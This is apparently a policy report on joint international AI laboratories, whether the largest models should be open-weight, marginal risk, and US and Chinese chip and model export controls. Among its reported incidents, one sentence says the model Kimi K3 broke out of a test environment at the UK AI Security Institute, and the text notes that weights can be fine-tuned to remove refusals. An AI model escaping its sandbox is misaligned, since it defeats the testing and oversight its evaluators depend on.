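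ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows how badly a joint project can go wrong when members contribute parts instead of money. Its seven members, including the United States, China and Russia, signed the agreement in 2006, and the reactor still isn't running. Tan and colleagues blame changing political and financial commitments for the delays, though fusion is also very difficult, so the way the project is organised isn't the only reason. Abecassis and colleagues want a joint AI laboratory to accept computing power, data and staff as contributions, but a laboratory that needs 100,000 identical chips in one place can't do much with ten smaller machines in ten countries.

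Spreading the work over several sites may also slow it down. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model this way took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. At that rate, a three-month run would take five to seven months. The experiment dates from 2022, and methods may have improved since.

Intelsat, an organisation for satellite communications, was much faster. Its members signed the first agreements in August 1964, and its first satellite was in orbit by April 1965. It moved quickly because the American member already had the technology, held a majority of the shares and managed the system. That supports Belfield's plan more than plans for independence from Washington. The comparison also fails because a telephone network becomes more useful to everyone when more countries join. A state that hopes to gain an advantage from its AI has no such reason to let others in.

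A frontier laboratory would have to guard its results in a way that none of the civilian projects did. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model parameters, and only the top two are meant to stop determined states. In 2024, according to Belfield, no AI company had reached even the third. Higher levels would mean vetting employees' finances and families, limiting their travel and making them work in windowless rooms. Many of the researchers the member countries hope to recruit would dislike this. Frontier laboratories also rely on trade secrets more than on patents, so the members would have to share secrets with one another while keeping them from everyone else.

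### Would it only add another competitor?

Campaigners for an international treaty on AI risks object that a joint laboratory would do little for safety unless frontier development also paused. They argue that the laboratory would be one more developer in the race, would stay two or three generations behind, and would take up money and political attention that would be better spent on a treaty.

A laboratory that far behind wouldn't put much pressure on the leaders. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's caution depends only on its distance from the closest rival, so a distant third has no effect on it. If the laboratory did catch up, it would add to the pressure, but it would also give its members the independence they had paid for. Supporters therefore have to choose between a project that may be useless and one that makes the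 race more dangerous.

A project with one of the smaller budgets seems much more likely to stay behind. Abecassis and colleagues and Petropoulos and colleagues both point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier with relatively little money. Leicht replies that the low costs people quote for such models cover only the final training run. SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to spend more than twice as much in 2026 as a European project would get in three years, yet Leicht counts xAI among the companies struggling to keep up.

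The leading companies also use their own AI agents to help develop their next models, an advantage that newcomers can't easily buy. Leicht reports that Anthropic already restricts the use of its best models for developing competing ones, and thinks other companies might do the same. He expects a joint project to need about two years to deploy a frontier model, even with $500 billion and some luck.

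Belfield responds to the worry about competition by suggesting that the remaining private and national projects could join his pilot project if it succeeded. Chipmakers could eventually sell their best chips only to the joint project for a time. One project would then replace many, and this version of the plan is the most likely to make development safer. But the US government would have to deny chips to its own companies or persuade them to join, and buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, and places the allied project first on safety and last on feasibility. His plan would also give one government great power over the technology, even if allies could object.

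### Insurance against being cut off

Supporters can accept that a joint model would lag and still want one as insurance. Leicht reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's model Fable 5 over a domestic cybersecurity worry, and that allies lost access although the dispute had nothing to do with them. He sees this as evidence that a country can't rely on American models even when it is on good terms with Washington.

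Yet he thinks a model that stays a few months behind would be poor insurance. He argues that if the United States keeps the best systems to itself, a lagging model won't help, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper than building one. This is too stark, because although an army may need the best model available, a tax office or hospital that has lost its supplier would much rather have last year's model than none. A lagging model therefore has some value in an emergency, and the question is how much to pay for it.

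Suppose a year-long cut-off would cost the five members in the table 1% of their income, or $335 billion, and a joint model would prevent half of that loss. A project costing $20.6 billion a year would then pay for itself if the yearly chance of a cut-off were above 12%. At Leicht's figure of $125 billion, the chance would have to be above 75%. The size of the loss is a guess, and open models that anyone can already download for free would prevent some of it. But the calculation shows why a cheap model that lags behind the frontier might be good insurance even if an expensive frontier model is not.

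Like the gigafactories, a joint model would depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, and a government ready to withhold models could withhold chips too. Members would therefore be safest ordering chips early. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea makes memory chips. To protect later deliveries, Leicht suggests that members threaten to stop selling both if Washington blocks the project. He calls this very risky because it would use up leverage that these countries could use for other purposes.

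Belfield thinks the allies could use the same assets to join an American project. If they could credibly build their own laboratory, the United States would have a reason to include them and treat them well. He questions how credible this is, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan need American protection against China. In any case, the bargaining power would come mostly from chip-making equipment, which these countries have whether or not they build a model.

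### A safer way to build AI

A public laboratory could also look for safer methods. It would have no shareholders waiting for the next release, so it could spend years on ideas that companies would drop. The first task Petropoulos and colleagues give their institution is research into how models work and how to make them reliable. Abecassis and colleagues hope that such a mission would attract researchers who distrust the big companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-author of their memo, has founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, to pursue a different approach to AI.

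Leicht considers LawZero and similar projects unlikely to succeed. If a better approach exists, he expects a company with more computing power and more staff to find it first. That may be true of a method that makes models more capable. The argument is less convincing for a method that makes them safer but slower or harder to sell, because companies have less reason to look for it. And if a public laboratory published such a method, leading companies could adopt it even if the laboratory never caught up with them.

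This benefit depends on what governments ask for. A laboratory that is judged by whether it matches the latest American model will face the same pressure as any other developer to cut precautions. It will also want to keep its best findings secret. If members mainly want safer AI, they should fund research and publish the results, which would cost only a small fraction of a frontier model's budget.

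### Starting small

Existing joint projects are much smaller than the proposals. The Trillion Parameter Consortium brings supercomputing centres and laboratories together to develop very large models for science. The French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are testing how two countries can train a model together while each keeps control of its own data.

The most ambitious official plan was for a non-profit laboratory backed by France, Germany and the European Commission. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations expected it to launch in early 2026 as the world's best-funded non-profit AI project, and welcomed the fact that it would not be under pressure to release products. By the summer, Leicht counted it among the good ideas that the Commission had watered down until little of their ambition was left.

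He thinks governments should either pay for the full project or not attempt it. Tan and colleagues would rather find out cheaply whether countries can work together at all. They propose that ten people from existing laboratories spend three months building a first service on open models, using 100,000 GPU-hours costing about $150,000. This would test whether the laboratories can agree on a single product and whether anyone wants to use it, both of which governments should know before they order a $20 billion cluster. Success would not show that the same laboratories could train a frontier model.

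## Should the largest models be open?

Most large models can be open without adding much danger, because people can already download others that are about as capable. The first model with a seriously dangerous skill, such as breaking into well-defended networks, is a harder case because nobody can recall it once copies have spread. A government can delay such a release in its own country. But in 2026 the best downloadable models nearly all came from China and were only about three to eight months behind the best closed ones, so most governments could keep such a skill from the public for only a few months.

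### Degrees of openness

Parameters are also called weights, hence the name "open-weight model". A closed model stays on the developer's machines, and customers use it through a website or an API, which connects it to other programs.

| What the developer offers | What outsiders can do | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Access through a website or API | use the model within the developer's rules | yes, at any time |
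| Downloadable weights | run, study and change the model on their own machines | no |
| Weights, training data and code | also check what the model learned from, or repeat the training | no |

A company that sells access to a model can read requests, block a customer or fix a fault overnight. Outsiders can test how the model answers, but they can't look inside it or repeat an experiment after the company replaces it.

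Users can run an open-weight model without the developer, who can't see what they do with it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. The licence still sets legal limits. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that other licences can restrict changes or redistribution. The developers of Apertus documented its training data as well as releasing its weights, so outsiders can check whether the data contained a particular test question.

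A free licence doesn't help someone who lacks the machines to run the model. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) treats openness as a matter of degree for this reason, and notes that no AI system has yet been certified as a digital public good. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has at least 2 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they fill at least 1,000 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip holds 80. Loading the model therefore takes at least 13 chips, which in practice means two servers of eight. At $2 per chip-hour, those 16 chips cost about $280,000 a year. A bank can pay this, but a small clinic would have to use a smaller model or rent the big one from a cloud company. If several companies host the same model, no single company can cut off the clinic's access.

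### What openness offers

In June 2026, a US government order took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for about three weeks. A downloaded model would have kept working. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* describes companies turning to open models afterwards. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. But the order came only in mid-June, so it probably explains little of that fall.

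Price probably explains more. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a November report by two US House committees, which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per word fragment as Chinese ones. In August, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure is a poor guide to the whole market because it leaves out both companies that run open models on their own machines and those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

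The committees also asked three companies why they use Chinese models. Airbnb valued the freedom to adapt them, and Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A ministry or university can likewise adapt an open model to a language or legal system that large companies neglect. Researchers can also examine a capable model's internals without its developer's permission.

The largest models are the hardest to keep open. Anyone may host an open-weight model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it, and the developer may never recover the cost of training. Chinese companies have accepted lower revenue in return for trust and worldwide use, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Meta once championed open models but has since stepped back from them. If training costs keep rising, fewer companies will be able to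 afford to give their models away, whatever governments decide.

### What can go wrong

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A company that discovers misuse of a closed model can block the user's account, but with an open model it can only publish a safer version, which criminals have no reason to install.

Criminals already use these models. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. DeepSeek also offers its models online, so the attacks don't by themselves show that the hackers needed the open weights. Ding and Anderson also report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to attack anyone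 else.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries most that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use publicly available information to make a biological weapon. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote to the US government earlier in 2026 to warn against "premature restrictions" on open models. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* notes that both men's views suit their businesses. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

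Rivals also gain from an open release, which can make a race more dangerous. In the full-information model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is 0.4 ahead with an enmity of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If publishing its weights halves its lead, the level drops to 0.25. Sharing could also make rivals less hostile, but enmity would have to halve too to restore safety to 0.5.

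The House committees fear that American companies will come to depend on China, and describe this as a deliberate Chinese strategy. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it after a dispute with Beijing, and depends on China only for the next version. The committees also warn of security flaws that ordinary tests might miss. Uren considers this warning vague, since it could apply to any AI system. DoorDash, the third company in the report, treats all of the model's output as untrustworthy and checks the model files for tampering.

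### Marginal risk

Releasing a dangerous model can add little to the danger that already exists. The marginal risk of a release is the harm that happens with it minus the harm that would have happened anyway, given existing tools and the defences against them. Those tools include search engines, older open models and closed models whose safeguards people have bypassed.

Suppose criminals try a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year and succeed in 2% of cases, and a new open model raises the success rate to 3%. The release adds 10 successful attacks a year, although criminals may use the model in all 30 successful attacks. If another developer will publish an equally good model four months later anyway, the release adds only about three attacks in total. If an equally good model is already available, the release adds none. The model may also help defenders find and repair weaknesses, which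 would lower the number further.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration applied this test in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time, but it may not hold for models that can carry out long hacking tasks by themselves, so someone has to repeat the test whenever open models gain a new skill.

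The test can miss a gradual increase in risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. In the example, five successive models that each add one percentage point would raise the number of successful attacks from 20 to 70 a year, even though no single release added more than 10. A regulator should therefore also compare each model with a baseline from a fixed date in the past. For a biological weapon, even a very small increase may be too much, because a single success could kill a great many people.

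### How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates measure the lag in time. They take an open model's test score and look up when a closed model first reached it.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | general capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
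| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | two Chinese models on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI calculation put the gap at 7 points, or three months. The one-month increase is too small to show that open models are falling behind. For cyber tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compares the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models.

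The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. Opus 4.6 was released in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, a little over four months later, so CAISI's six-month figure for the lag may be too high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a version of GPT from 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 was still clearly worse than the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scoring 51 to its 60 on an index in the same article.

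Open models seem to lag further behind on cyber tasks than they do in general, which is reassuring because hacking is currently among the best documented dangers. But all these estimates cover only models that the testers could use. Anthropic gives its Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and laboratories test new models before announcing them. The estimates therefore understate how far open models are behind the best systems in existence.

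### What one country's rule can achieve

Suppose that in the summer of 2026 the US government had banned American companies from publishing model weights. The best open models were Chinese, so criminals could still have downloaded them, and American start-ups would have had even fewer domestic alternatives. The ban would have mattered only if an American company had wanted to publish a frontier model. It would then have delayed public access to that level of ability by roughly the lag in the table.

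If a closed model finds thousands of software flaws, companies can repair many of them in the months before a downloadable model can find them too. The delay helps less with weaknesses that defenders can't fix in half a year, such as a lack of vaccines.

China's decisions matter more, because Chinese laboratories provide nearly all current open models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* If Beijing kept its best models closed, the lag would probably grow for everyone. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects that China, like the United States, will not want dangerous models to be open.

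### The EU's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act allows open release. It requires anyone who offers a foundation model (a "general-purpose AI model" in the Act) in the EU to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts open-source developers from the first two requirements. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute it, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use.

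The exemption ends if a model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk. Article 51 presumes such a risk once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put smaller models in this category. The developer must then test the model, including against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

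Some of these duties make little sense for an open model. Protecting the weights from theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them, and reducing a risk after release works only for users who install the new version. The Act is therefore most effective for an open model before its weights are published. The Commission has been able to fine developers of foundation models since August 2026, but a fine doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

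Apertus was trained with about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, a third below the threshold, so it keeps the exemption. According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. The exemption therefore covers most publicly funded models in Europe but not the largest models that European companies might download.

### American support for open weights

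US federal law sets no special limit on publishing model weights. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, and in November 2026 a White House official told Reuters that "strong support" for them was long-standing policy. But in August the White House did not include open-weight AI in its list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

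Open models are also exempt from the US government's safety review. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets officials examine certain models up to 30 days before release. In August the White House told companies how this would work, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review would exclude open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the exemption covers open models made by American companies and that the White House didn't plan to publish the rules. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, added that the review is voluntary and applies to closed models with the most advanced hacking skills, and that open models might have to undergo it later if they improve enough.

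This makes sense only while American open models are well behind. If a review misses something, a company can withdraw a closed model but not an open one, so checking before release matters more for open models. A better rule would apply the same skill threshold to open and closed models.

The administration is less friendly towards Chinese models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that the White House prefers bans on specific models. Officials have also discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The administration had imposed neither measure by late 2026. The House committees recommended that the United States develop its own open models, which Uren considers their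 best idea. This would reduce dependence on Chinese models more than a ban would, because companies choose them for their price and quality.

Licensing open models would also face legal and practical obstacles. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but wants any licensing system to protect speech anyway. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

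### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and science proposed new export controls on 23 AI technologies. A developer would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or architecture if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the controls would ban some exports outright, including models trained on data the state classes as "core" and software that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure.

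No released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, but four had more than 2 trillion parameters, according to ChinaTalk. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters but saves compute by using only about 95 billion of them for each word fragment. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per fragment for each parameter in use, so Alibaba would have to train the model on about 175 trillion fragments to reach 10^26 operations. Training it on 15 trillion fragments, the number used for Apertus, would take about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold. A limit on compute alone can therefore miss some very large models. Developers can also easily avoid a limit on parameters by making their models slightly smaller.

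The top-ten condition is the vaguest. The draft does not specify a ranking body, and it counts rankings for safety, training efficiency and number of users as well as performance. A modest model could therefore need a licence because it is popular.

The effect on open models depends on how officials apply the exceptions. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls, but a new model isn't public until someone publishes it. In ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for that first release and says they would let exports go ahead almost as soon as the developer reports them. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export.

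The licensing rules were still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Since 16 October, exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, which Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) stresses is different from licensing. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration for open releases and foreign licences by 22 October, according to an account linked to state television, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). So far, Beijing has given itself a way to stop open releases but hasn't publicly used it.

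The thresholds may soon affect many more models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The rules could therefore speed up the spread of powerful models for a few months, although they are meant to slow it.

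| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for open models | 10^25 operations | none | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or top ten |
| What happens above it | full safety duties | – | export licence, automatic for open release |
| Status in December 2026 | in force | voluntary review exempts American open models | draft, with registration in force |

### Should publicly funded models be open?

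Taxpayers who have paid for a model have a good claim to use it, and letting others use it too costs the state almost nothing. Publishing the weights also lets researchers check the work and lets companies and public bodies build on it without paying again. The EU's frontier competition is less open, since it requires wide access only for users in Europe.

One objection to opening a model is that foreign companies would benefit without contributing. This matters little for a model like Apertus, which is valuable for its languages and documentation and whose developers don't have to recover their costs from customers. It matters more for a joint frontier project meant to cover its costs by selling a service, since any cloud company could offer the same model for less. Governments planning such a project have to decide early whether they want an income or an open model.

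Safety is a weaker objection at present, because the public models trained so far are much less capable than the best open-weight ones and add almost no risk. The objection would become serious if a public laboratory reached the frontier. A sensible funding contract would make openness the default but let the funder delay publication if tests show a dangerous capability. It would also make an exception for training data, because developers often have no right to republish the texts they used. They can still publish the scripts for collecting them.

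Public bodies also need help to use what they have paid for. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend funding training data in local languages and the computing power to adapt and run open models. Without this support, a free model would mainly benefit companies that already own a data centre.

### Release in stages

A developer can release a model in stages instead of keeping it secret permanently or publishing it immediately. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version. The developer of a modern model could first test a copy without safeguards, as the Apertus team did. It could then give defenders access so they can repair weaknesses, and later sell access to everyone while watching for misuse. It would publish the weights last, because that is the only step it can't undo.

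Chinese developers have begun to take some of these precautions. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba published the latest version of its flagship model without its weights. The companies may have acted out of concern about misuse, to please Beijing or, in Alibaba's case, to earn more from the model.

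Removing a skill isn't a lasting safeguard, since users may be able to train it back in. The tests can also miss abilities that users discover later, and a company under pressure to publish is a poor judge of its own results. A government can help by having an independent body run the tests and by setting in advance the skill levels that would delay publication. It should also give each delay an end date, after which the developer may publish unless new tests show that the danger remains. Otherwise a delay could become a permanent ban, which would give users in other countries even more reason to download models from elsewhere.

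## Who should be allowed to buy the best chips and use the strongest models?

A government that wants to stay ahead has good reason to withhold its newest chips from a rival's leading laboratories. American controls have probably held down China's compute, but the best Chinese models are still only months behind American ones. The case for restricting access to a finished model by nationality is much weaker. The United States tried this in June 2026, cut off everyone, including allies and its own citizens, and gave up after 18 days. It makes more sense to offer the ordinary version of a model widely and check who gets access to the most dangerous functions.

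### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American chip controls. It measures chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the length corrects for this. An Nvidia H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832.

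Anyone who wants to export a covered chip needs a licence. BIS normally refuses one under a "presumption of denial", but the exporter has a real chance under case-by-case review. Since 15 January 2026, the rule for China has allowed case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 that read their memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). The table uses performance figures from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The last column of the table shows how many chips it takes to exceed 12 million TPP, the limit that a newer rule sets for renting computing power to Chinese companies.

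| Chip | TPP | Case-by-case review for China | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | yes | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | yes | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | no | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | no | 223 |

BIS also keeps a list of barred buyers, the Entity List. For some Chinese chip designers on it, the ban extends to goods made abroad with American technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains that a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) needs a licence before it can send these designers the chips they designed. Washington can control chips that never pass through the United States because TSMC, the main maker of advanced chips, depends on American technology.

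A chip designer barred by export controls could still order chips through a front company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging firms to check more carefully whom they are working for. BIS presumes that an advanced chip falls under the controls unless the designer is approved or the foundry can show otherwise.

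### From a ban to licensed sales

The controls began on 7 October 2022. The first version also set a threshold for how fast chips exchange data with each other, so Nvidia made chips with slower links for China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap and also restricted sales to companies headquartered in China that operate in other countries. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers with different access to chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

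President Trump then loosened the controls on China. In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, he said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under the January rule, these exports must not delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Nvidia may ship China at most half as many H200s as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

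Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing held up the deliveries. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that shipments were still negligible in July. The first ones arrived in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, according to a Reuters report cited in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already cleared US controls.

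For the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of the chip family that includes the H200. Spread over the 600,000 stored chips that Reuters reported, that would be $4,000 each, but such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or there are fewer than 600,000.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why or saying for how long. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Jensen Huang, the main advocate of the sales, had lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. The US government had also announced stricter rules on 16 November.

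### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that can't buy the best chips can rent them in another country. After the early controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop both these rentals and smuggling through third countries.

A supplier now needs a licence to deliver advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. The supplier must ask how the data centre screens its customers, including how it checks who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows that it will exceed the limit. Data centres already above the limit must get a licence within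 90 days, or by 17 February 2027. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers training a model on behalf of such a company.

The limit is far too low for frontier training. A customer can rent 757 H200s without exceeding it. If each did as much work as a chip in the Swiss computer Alps, they would take 11 months to repeat the main Apertus training run and almost 70 years to complete one on the scale of Grok 4. But a company could stay within the limit by renting 757 chips in each of many unconnected data centres. Although it couldn't easily train one big model on them, it could run finished models for its customers. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts systems that recommend products or videos.

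BIS claims that large rentals of this kind have been illegal since 2023. That surprised the industry, because BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service wasn't an export. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority to remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it lacked the authority. A court may therefore have to decide how far the rule can go.

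The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) mentions a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates. In the five countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the deliveries. A Malaysian firm therefore needs a licence to equip a data centre in Malaysia, but Microsoft doesn't. The rule may reduce smuggling, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local firms that a government might want to build up.

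### What the controls have done to China's AI industry

Chinese companies are short of compute, so they rent it abroad and buy smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, so the controls let many chips through. But smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, and large purchases are hard to hide. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that US officials have wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a restricted list.

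Beijing's own import limits also kept out a lot of compute in 2026. An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong hold almost as much compute as smugglers had brought in over several years. Admitting them would have raised China's total compute by nearly a third from its end-2025 level. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Beijing restricted the imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, although Chinese companies needed more computing power.

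Domestic chips are replacing Nvidia's in the Chinese market, but mostly because imports have shrunk. Huawei's output is still tiny next to Nvidia's. Beijing wanted to make its own chips long before the export controls, and said so in its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015. The controls probably made Beijing more determined and gave Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. Nobody can measure how much of the chipmakers' growth would have happened without them.

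Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese hardware is. By October 2026 the largest Chinese training runs had used about as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4 did four years earlier, or a twenty-fifth as much as Grok 4. Yet the estimates in the previous section put the best open models, nearly all of them Chinese, about three to eight months behind American ones. Better algorithms can explain part of why the models are so close, because algorithms spread through publications and staff who change jobs. Some Chinese companies may also have copied abilities from American models, and the tests may miss weaknesses that a bigger training run would have removed.

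Neither the small gap nor the large difference in compute shows whether the controls worked. Without them, there might be no gap at all. China's leading AI firms earn far less from AI than OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. The American share of newly delivered computing power also rose in the first half of 2026, just after Washington loosened its rules. American spending and Beijing's import limits explain that rise better than any new American restriction.

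The November rule may have a clearer effect. Rented machines made up about a fifth of China's compute in November, and many of the rental contracts need a licence by February. But Beijing could replace much of the lost compute by letting in the chips from Hong Kong.

### Cutting off foreigners from a model

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, with safeguards against misuse for hacking and other dangerous tasks. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users'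 nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes what it calls the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Export law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). The rule was meant for laboratories and factories, but applying it to a model with hundreds of millions of users means checking every customer's nationality.

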